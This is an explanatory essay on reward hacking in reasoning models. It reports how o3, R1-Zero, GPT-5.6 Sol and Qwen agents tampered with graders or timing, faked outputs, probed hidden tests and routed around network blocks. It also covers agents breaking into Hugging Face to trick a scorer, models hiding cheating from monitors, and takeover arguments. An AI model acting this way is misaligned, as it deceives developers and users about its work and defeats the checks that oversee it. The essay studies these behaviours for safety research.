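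None of these experiments gave a network a flawed measure to exploit. Leela and the Sokoban networks used look-ahead on the tasks they were trained to do, and nobody tested whether look-ahead could also find a loophole that training had never rewarded.

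## What changes when a trained model reasons its way to an exploit?

Researchers had to take measurements inside Leela and the Sokoban networks to learn whether the networks looked ahead. Today's reasoning models do much of their looking ahead in the chain of thought, ordinary text that they write before they answer or act.

Developers first train such a model to predict text. They then give it problems that a computer can mark, such as programming tasks with tests, and use reinforcement learning to make the reasoning that led to high marks more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the model can still try things out by writing some reasoning, running a command, reading the result and writing more, sometimes many times before it submits an answer.

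A reasoning model is therefore an optimized artifact that can also search. Gradient descent shaped its habits, as it shaped the policy with four responses. But on a given task the model can propose several approaches, test them and keep the one that works, much as Murphy's program did with button presses in Tetris. Part of this search happens outside the network, because tools supply the scores and the accumulated text stores the results.

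Training may also strengthen the searching itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of how models answer difficult science questions, conjectures that this happens when the reward depends only on the final answer, because guessing and checking then sometimes earns full marks while giving up earns nothing. This conjecture still needs to be tested in a controlled training experiment.

Repeated trying can also make exploits more common in training. EleutherAI's training had few exploits to strengthen because the models seldom tried one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each try has a 5% chance of producing a working exploit, and that a model gets 20 independent tries and can see which ones worked. It will find an exploit in 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, of its attempts at the task. Training then has far more successful exploits to strengthen, along with the habit of trying again after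 a failure.

### A program that got better at cheating

A 2025 post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, draws the same contrast as Rogero between accidental and deliberate exploits. In one of its examples, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring program, which o3 could read, ran a reference solution and then o3's program, checked that their outputs matched, and gave faster programs better scores.

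o3 immediately decided to copy the reference solution's output, and a comment in its code called this a "cheating route". The first version crashed because of a bug, which o3 fixed on the next try. It kept revising the program and eventually tampered with the time measurement, so that it could record any running time it wanted.

The idea of copying seems to have come from habit, because o3 started with it instead of weighing it against honest approaches. o3 then seems to have searched for better versions, running each one, reading the result and changing the program to score better. Both happened within a single attempt, so sorting whole models into those that search for exploits and those that don't makes little sense.

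### Telling a model not to cheat

In the same assessment, METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of all its attempts across two sets of tasks. METR gave much higher rates in its June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Rogero reproduces a table from that report comparing five wordings of the prompt.

| Wording | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
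| Asks for the kind of solution the designer had in mind | 95% |
| Asks the model not to cheat | 80% |
| Asks the model not to reward hack | 70% |
| Says the result will help Alzheimer's researchers and asks for no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero's version of the table omits the task and the number of runs, so the rise from 80% to 95% may be chance. Still, cheating stayed very common under every wording. A model that cheated only because it had misunderstood the user should have stopped when the user gave explicit instructions. Beyond that, the table doesn't help distinguish a strong habit from a search for a high score. Instructions might fail to change a habit, and they might also fail to change a search for a high score because they don't alter the scoring.

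Other experiments have found mixed results from instructions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzles such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the model could find a hidden solution or exploit a bug. Stricter instructions lowered the rate of hacking in all five models but never to zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and its judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. A rule requiring valid methods didn't reliably reduce hacking, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 percentage points more often with the rule than without it.

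For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python problems, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For instance, one specification required a palindrome checker to ignore punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the test file, and said they would accept the task when all tests passed. Five of the seven models cheated in 65% to 100% of their attempts, nearly always by changing their program to satisfy the bad test.

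Ozer and Nti then added that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in the next 280 attempts. But the addition both clarified what the user wanted and gave the models a second way to have their work accepted, so it could have stopped cheating by a model that tried to follow the user's wishes or by one that only sought acceptance.

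### What the written reasons are worth

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks they could solve honestly, such as searching logs, building a small prediction model or speeding up a program. The prompts didn't mention cheating or oversight. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

In one task, a model had to extract certain entries from a large log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. o3 noticed a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader and copied them in two steps. In another task, R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission and saw that it only checked for three numbers and the presence of a model file, so the model made up plausible numbers and saved an empty file.

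Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman concludes that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A typical rationale for opening the grader's files was that this would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". Taken at face value, this means the model compared two options by efficiency and picked the more efficient one, which is a small search.

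Ozer and Nti had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, read the reasoning behind 467 cheating attempts, 103 of which were GPT-5.6 Sol's own. In 97% of the attempts, both judges agreed that the model had recognized the conflict between the test and the specification. In 34%, the model described its approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. It is therefore very unlikely that these models cheated without realizing it, as the Q*bert agent did. But a model can recognize a conflict and still respond to it out of habit, so these results are weak evidence about how the models chose to cheat.

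Written reasoning can also omit what influenced the model's actions. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that models from two stages of o3's training run wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's work on the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. A model's general statements don't predict its behavior well either. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas and then cheated in 86% of the coding attempts.

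### Does more reasoning mean more cheating?

Varying how much a model reasons is one way to study its exploits without relying on what it writes. More reasoning should give a model that exploits by reflex a chance to reconsider, but it should produce more exploits in a model that reasons its way to them. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tried this in eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, a customer service model could choose to send a rating link only to customers who seemed likely to rate it well. In another, a sales model could meet its quota by recording an invalid sale.

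All six models in the comparison exploited the settings more often with high reasoning effort than with low. The effect was weak, and in three cases the error bars overlapped. But every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales setting, more reasoning made the Claude models exploit less, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited more. The two Claude models had their highest exploitation rates, or tied for them, when they wrote no reasoning.

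This result suggests that both kinds of exploit occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. But it underestimates what longer reasoning can contribute, because the researchers chose exploits that weak models could also carry out, and reasoning can't add much to an exploit that any model finds immediately.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training raised the average exploit rate by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the heavy use of coding problems in such training. They couldn't tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

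Thaman made a similar comparison between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. V3, whose training was mostly supervised, exploited 0.6% of the time, against 13.9% for R1-Zero. Thaman considers this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploits, while the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it suggestive. The survey's wording is safer for this one pair, since the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining. Together with the four pairs, though, the result makes a fairly good case that reinforcement learning increases cheating.

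### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face incident

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to spoil METR's (2026) attempt to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. METR counted as cheating any behavior that improved the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

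| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do, and it suspects that prompt wording also affects how much a model cheats. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. Such a submission isn't a solution and helps only if the model uses the information later, a kind of step that the CoinRun agent's learned rules never had to cover.

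A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research studied what the agents had written. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

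The agents also wrongly concluded from a paper about the evaluation that the scorer would fail them if they had plainly cheated, and they put effort into making their cheating look legitimate. They can't have got this idea from the scorer's verdicts, so they were acting on something they had read. Training may still have contributed a good deal. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months during training, so successful cheating may already have strengthened some of the behavior seen in July.

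### Is the model searching, or describing a habit?

This evidence could mean that a reasoning model searches for whatever will score highest and records the search in its text. It could also mean that the model carries out habits that training strengthened and adds words that sound like deliberation. The second interpretation is plausible for the Claude models that exploited most when they wrote no reasoning. It also fits Gemini 3.6 Flash, which cheated in all 120 of its attempts at Ozer and Nti's original problems, whatever the conditions. The two interpretations lead to different predictions in at least three situations.

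An exploit in an unfamiliar setting would be evidence of search if training had never rewarded it or a close variant. Rogero describes a promising case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which benchmark it was facing, found the answers online and decoded them, and it failed in 16 other attempts. But only the developer has the records to check whether training had rewarded something similar. Experiments that control the training, such as EleutherAI's with 13 unseen kinds of exploit, are better suited to this question.

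A model that searches for exploits should try a different one when its first fails, while a model with a fixed habit should repeat itself or stop. The post on sophisticated reward hacking describes a task in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that trains a model. After several legitimate attempts failed, o1-preview wrote a script that copied the reference model and added random noise to imitate training. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained, by contrast, often gave up after one exploit. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a prompt about repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among three models, while a threat of shutdown had no effect. But they noticed this pattern after the fact, and their preregistered test, which combined the two kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction.

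Reinforcement learning rewards persistence on honest work too, so a model may keep trying simply because trying again usually worked. Its persistence doesn't prove that it is after a high score.

The last test is to change the scorer, or what the model believes about the scorer, and keep everything else the same. In half of the attempts, Ozer and Nti told the models that a human auditor would review every change to a file.

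| Model | Cheated without auditor notice | Cheated with auditor notice | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | Never cheated |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | Never cheated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

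Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 responded clearly. The preregistered test across the first five models narrowly missed significance, and Ozer and Nti added Kimi and Gemini afterwards. Even a clear response is ambiguous, because a notice about an auditor may just remind a model to behave well. Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and in their experiment the late o3 checkpoint followed the grader. They also cite an Anthropic result in which researchers found internal activity in Claude Fable 5 that tracked the grader. Suppressing that activity changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward, which is evidence that the model was using its representation of the grader to score well.

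Habit is usually enough to explain simple exploits. It is a poor explanation of GPT-5.6 Sol's probing of hidden tests or the agents' effort to understand their scorer, unless the habit is to look for a way to raise the score, try it and look again. A model that learned this habit in training has learned to search, and it can then find exploits that never came up in training. Turner's prediction is about whether such a model wants the score for its own sake, and none of these tests settles that.

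### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero's survey describes the evidence as mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, as they might if they are better at searching for exploits. A report by Cursor, which makes coding software, found that they generally do, except in OpenAI's GPT family. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that can't be passed without cheating, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, which tests longer coding projects, more capable models cheated less.

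Two newer rankings suggest that the developer matters at least as much as capability. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A tracker from the security company Gray Swan puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The rates differ a great deal between the two rankings, but in both, Claude cheats far less than Grok and Gemini, which also come from leading developers.

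Even Claude's good record on reward hacking depends on the test. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had complained about. But when Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark, the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* flagged one pattern in every model, then decided it was more likely ordinary engineering.

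Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat but more honest work to do. The median honest solution rose from 12 to 23 tool calls, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increases for the most honest models were too small to be individually significant. In *Coding or Cheating?*, more models also tended to try to cheat on harder tasks.

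A more capable model may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it can do more of them honestly, then cheat more when given tasks at the edge of its ability. This might explain why some of the results conflict, though nobody has tested it across these benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models, and asks researchers to report whether the model could inspect the tests, how many runs they did and what they counted as an exploit.

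A low rate may mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehavior better. The Gray Swan tracker gives GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, a rate of 0.8%. METR had found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. It warned that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehavior, since they could have learned to evade detection.

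## Does removing an exploit and retraining produce the next one?

When developers catch a model cheating, they can change the reward function to stop rewarding that exploit, then retrain. If the model then seems to cheat less, it may have started doing the task as intended, or it may have found an exploit nobody has noticed. The best-known argument that it will find another exploit is about an agent that has a goal and plans how to achieve it.

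### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an AI whose criterion ranks some option X highest. If the programmers dislike X and add a penalty for it, the AI's new top choice is likely to be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps carry out the garbage. When it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin, the programmers penalize heroin, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it considers inventing a new one. After later patches, it plans to build a machine that gives people drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin. After the last patch, it goes back to carrying out the garbage until it is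 too capable to edit and thinks of altering people's brains directly.

Arbital gives three preconditions for a similar exploit to replace one that has been removed. The AI must pursue outcomes, or another search process must be able to find a similar option once the first is unavailable. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because anyone who forbids the center square can check that no other square does the same job. Chess is rich enough but fails the third, because a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep patching its definition of a good position.

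Gradient descent is itself a search, and it runs again each time developers patch the reward and retrain. Repeated training can therefore move a policy from one exploit to a similar one even if the policy has no goals and considers no alternatives. The main difference is that a planner can switch exploits as soon as the penalty applies, whereas a policy without search switches only through retraining.

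A commenter on the article doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes an objective minus improvised penalties for bad solutions, because the approach looked doomed. Developers now train coding models with similar rewards, although the resulting models may not be maximizers.

### Patching the four-response example

In the four-response example, the reward model scored confident wrong answers at 0.9, and training at τ = 0.1 made them 56.5% of responses. (A smaller τ means more optimization.) Suppose the developers notice this, lower that score to 0.1, and retrain from the starting policy.

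| Training | Careful | Hedge | Confident wrong | Invented quotation | True value with patch | True value without patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.3 | 86.3% | 11.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| τ = 0.1 | 90.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| τ = 0.05 | 48.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| τ = 0.03 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

At τ = 0.1 the patch works, with a true value of 0.91 compared with 0.82 for the untrained policy. A developer who stopped there would have good reason to think the problem was solved. But at τ = 0.05 about half of the responses contain an invented quotation, and at τ = 0.03 nearly all do.

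The formula for the trained policy shows where the patch gives way. For an exploit e and an honest response h, it implies

p(e) / p(h) = (p0(e) / p0(h)) · exp((r(e) − r(h)) / τ)

so the exploit becomes more common than the honest response once τ falls below

(r(e) − r(h)) / ln(p0(h) / p0(e))

The confident wrong answer beats the careful one once τ falls below 0.3 / ln 14, or 0.114, while the invented quotation does so only below 0.25 / ln 140, or 0.051. The patch therefore lets the developers more than halve τ before cheating wins, mainly because the untrained policy rarely invents quotations.

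The quotation's score never changed. Before the patch, training kept it rare because confident wrong answers scored slightly higher. Once those were gone, the quotation had the highest score in the table.

Developers often continue from a model they have already trained. Suppose they apply the patch to the policy from the first round at τ = 0.1, measure drift from that policy, and train again at τ = 0.1. Invented quotations then make up 51% of responses instead of 8%, because the first round had already made them nearly seven times as common and the pressure of the two rounds adds up.

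### Penalties that move a bias elsewhere

The same thing can happen with real reward models. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for a correction that makes a policy rely less on one irrelevant feature and more on another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a strong public reward model and subtracted points for every token in the response. They did four runs with no penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

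| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In the third row, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty probably caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models already score hedged answers lower. The rise in confidence is small, though, and some of the accuracy may have been lost because the answers were shorter.

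They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses, which is how developers usually check a patched reward, can distinguish a patch that worked from one that moved the bias or overcorrected, even if the testers know the true value of every response. The proof constructs four starting policies for which the test data look the same but the trained policies turn out differently. In the four-response example, a sample of 100 responses from the untrained policy has a 61% chance of containing no invented quotation. Testing can succeed if it also examines the outputs of policies optimized against the old and new rewards, and tracks features besides the one the patch targets. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to certify its success.

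Overcorrection is common too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, with correct answers in a short version (about 170 words) and a padded one (about 480). An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favored short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

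Fein and colleagues tried a more precise correction. They found the direction in the reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the length bias, and the same method reduced biases against expressions of uncertainty and in favor of answers in certain positions. It failed on sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could get right unaided, they favored a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and removing the relevant direction also made them less likely to favor a user's correct answer. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies against the corrected models, so their results show which weaknesses remain but not how far training would exploit them.

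### Blocking a coding agent

The most practical evidence comes from models that learn to fix software. Alibaba's Qwen Team builds training tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed on GitHub, so an agent can pass the tests by finding the correct fix in the project's later history and copying it.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two rounds of patching. The team first removed the links and labels that led to each project's later history. As reinforcement learning went on, the agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history with other commands. Agents need the network for legitimate work such as installing packages, so the team blocked only commands that contained both a project's address and a network tool, and had the system tell the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading transcripts, the team concluded that this had effectively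 eliminated the cheating.

These workarounds closely fit the nearest-unblocked pattern, because each one gets the same fix by a slightly different route. The final claim of success is weaker evidence, because the team gives no rates and people who read transcripts mostly catch the kinds of cheating they know to look for.

A few months later, the same team published *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which does give rates, for a different model, Qwen-Turbo. The team had again cleaned the projects' histories and had switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then counted suspicious behavior in the training attempts. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

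| Behavior | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation program | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Trying an exploit the team had blocked was no longer associated with success, but retrieving a solution from somewhere else still was. These are only associations, and a model that is already failing may be more likely to tamper, which would lower the pass rates in the last two rows. But an association is enough for reinforcement learning to make a behavior more common.

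The team added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward for matches. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model examined new attempts, especially those that had passed, and added any new trick to the list. On three sets of software bugs, the share of attempts that passed using a listed trick fell from 28.6% to 0.6% on average, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone judging only by the tests would have chosen the model that cheated.

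*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep updating their checks. Its results fit that conclusion but can't establish it. Both the training and the measurement depend on the same monitor, so a successful exploit missing from the monitor's list counts as a clean solution.

OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for more than two months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Rogero, the company revoked the models' administrator access, repaired the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to pass messages through the same system. Agents that can try commands and read the results may find a substitute without further training, so we can't tell from this case how much of the change came from training.

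### Patching one known loophole

A small controlled experiment in *Steering RL Training* gives some idea of which kind of patch works best. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solves programming problems, and the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. If the model's code defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real one, and the model can make it approve anything.

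Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of responses. In every run without a patch, the model found the loophole within about 100 rounds of training. The trained models exploited it in 79% of test responses, and in another 14% they solved the problem correctly but supplied their own checker anyway.

The researchers then added a monitor that flagged cheating, and either subtracted points from flagged responses or left them out of the training update. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero and leaving responses out reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. Leaving responses out was a little less effective, probably because it kept responses that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the checker. These responses became more common during training and seem to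 have led to some cheating.

Because real monitors make mistakes, the size of the penalty matters. If an exploit earns r, the monitor catches it with probability q and the penalty is P, the exploit earns r − qP on average. Training still strengthens the exploit whenever this exceeds the average reward. As an invented example, suppose a correct solution and an exploit each earn 1, the penalty is 1 and the monitor catches 90% of cheating. Cheating then earns 0.1 on average. If honest attempts at a hard problem succeed only 5% of the time, they earn 0.05, half as much. In one run with a 90% accurate monitor, enough cheating went unpenalized for it to become habitual.

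Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a great deal of it, typically 40% to 60%. With only three runs for each set-up, small differences between the remedies mean little. The researchers also tested only one loophole, which they had built themselves. The experiment shows that developers can close a known exploit without harming the model's honest work, but the model had no second loophole to move to.

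### Inoculation prompting

Training a model not to misbehave can also fail by working only on the kinds of tasks used in training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that models that learned to reward hack became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary, later training with human feedback removed this misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

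Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, then remove the instruction when training ends. The hope is that cheating with permission teaches the model less about being dishonest in general. Rogero adds that researchers don't have a good understanding of why it works, and that a 2026 study by Jan Dubiński and colleagues found gaps in the technique.

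In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation prompting gave only modest protection. Once the instruction was removed, some runs cheated little, while others had learned the cheat almost completely. The wording that protected best, which described the loophole outright, also harmed the model's programming most. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic tested whether cheating led to other misbehavior, while the small experiment in *Steering RL Training* tested whether the model went on cheating. Inoculation prompting doesn't reduce the reward for the exploit during training, so it limits the damage from cheating more than it removes the cheating.

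### Does correction reward better concealment?

AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra made the most worrying version of the argument in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company that trains a very capable model on many kinds of tasks with human feedback. The people giving the feedback sometimes reward deceptive work because they don't recognize the deception, and mark it down when they do.

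The model could learn from these corrections to be honest or to avoid whatever people catch, and both lessons fit the corrections equally well. But wherever an undetected deception scores higher than honest work, a model that avoids detection gets more reward. Each round of corrections would then remove clumsy deceptions and leave careful ones. Cotra's imagined model understands how its developers train it, but selection can produce the same result without understanding, as it did with Ofria's self-copying programs. Some experimental evidence also supports her worry, since penalizing the visible signs of cheating can make a model hide them and keep cheating.

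Removing one exploit may not produce another, because gradient descent makes small changes to the current policy based on what it already does, rather than searching every possible policy for the highest scorer. If a model mostly does honest work and sometimes cheats crudely, penalizing the cheating may simply leave it doing honest work. An elaborate deception that earns reward only when several things go right may never come up in training.

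In the four-response example at τ = 0.05, the policy gave 1.06 invented quotations for every careful answer both before and after the patch. The patch penalized confident wrong answers, and the probability they lost went to the remaining responses in proportion to what each already had. So the correction didn't favor the remaining exploit over honest work. The exploit did well because the reward model scored it higher than careful answers and training pushed hard enough for the difference to matter. Cotra's conclusion requires both conditions, and the model must also try the concealed exploit often enough for training to find it.

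The different kinds of response aren't independent in a real network, so a penalty for one kind of false statement might make other kinds rarer too. But a model that has long been cheating openly may need only a small change to cheat discreetly and a large one to solve the problem. The local-movement reply is therefore most convincing when developers correct a model early, before cheating becomes a habit, and on tasks it can do honestly.

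Reasoning models weaken the reply further, because they can come upon a concealed exploit by trying several approaches within one task.

### When patching ends

Patching can succeed completely if there are few exploits and developers can find them all. In the four-response example, a second patch that cuts the invented quotation's score to 0.1 leaves the careful answer with the highest score. Training at τ = 0.05 then produces careful answers 99.9% of the time, and more pressure raises that share. Real tasks have more than four possible responses, but developers can sometimes close a whole class of exploits at once. Turning off network access for a task that doesn't need it removes every exploit that depends on the network, including those nobody has thought of. Arbital recommends a general form of this approach, in which designers list what an AI may do instead of what it may not do.

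Developers can also correct the reward for the behavior they want. Suppose the confident wrong answer still scores 0.9 and the invented quotation 0.85, but developers improve the reward model until it scores careful answers at 0.95. At τ = 0.05, 97% of responses are then careful, although both exploits still score high.

The Qwen Team did something similar for web pages. When a model judged pages from their code and screenshots, training produced longer and longer code, which raised the judge's scores. The team switched to a judge that scores what happens when a program clicks and types through the page in a real browser. With that reward, the pages scored better on new tasks and the code stopped growing. The new judge is still a proxy, but it tests whether the page works, which padding the code doesn't improve.

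Developers who can't find every exploit or reliably reward the right behavior can still limit the optimization pressure. A patch holds as long as τ stays above the threshold for every remaining exploit, but calculating those thresholds requires knowing how the reward model scores exploits nobody has found. Lamparth and colleagues instead recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the patched reward, by best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and checking what else has changed. This test covers only the amount of pressure it applies. Developers who keep retraining the same model also have to measure drift from the original, because in the patched example two rounds at τ = 0.1 did as much damage as one at τ = 0.05.

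## If two policies behave the same, does it matter which one searches?

In the four-response example, the policy trained at τ = 0.1 and best-of-16 sampling both give the confident wrong answer about 56% of the time, though only best-of-16 sampling searches. Someone who acts on that answer is equally badly off either way, but researchers disagree about whether the difference between the systems still matters.

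### The case for judging by behavior

The simplest argument that it doesn't matter which policy searches is that harm comes from what a system does. Barnett relied on this argument when he proposed the term "malign generalization". Behavior is also much easier to observe than the inside of a large network.

A more philosophical argument is that "maximizes something" is an empty description. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* presents a version from Rohin Shah, in which any behavior maximizes some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. A creature twitching on the ground maximizes the function that returns 1 whenever the creature does what it actually does. Such a function also exists for both the trained policy and the best-of-16 sampler, so saying that each maximizes something doesn't distinguish them. Nora Belrose,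 an AI researcher, considers goals only "somewhat useful fictions" that help predict a system's behavior in some domains.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with a measure under which a mouse is goal-directed toward cheese to the extent that "it is trying to get cheese" predicts its moves. Without the cheese, every route is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. Even with the cheese there, the same moves could fit a mouse that wants that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

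They don't think looking inside a policy solves the problem, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and fed their raw weights to a classifier, which did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned.

That experiment is a weak test of what researchers can learn from a network's internals. The team that studied the Sokoban network found its planning algorithm by working out what particular weights computed, not by feeding all of them to a classifier. The argument about cheese is stronger, but it concerns goals, and whether a system searches is a narrower question. Researchers don't need to know what goals the sampler has, if any, to establish that it generates drafts, scores them and picks one.

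### The case for looking inside

If two policies gave the same responses in every possible situation, they would do the same harm. But nobody can check every situation, so in practice "they behave the same" means that they have behaved the same so far. The main reason to look inside them is to learn how they might behave in the future.

Filan regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, much as Hubinger and colleagues regard optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. He points out that one purpose of defining optimization is to help people avoid running dangerous optimizers, so they should be able to apply the definition to a program before running it. He concedes that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet produced such a definition.

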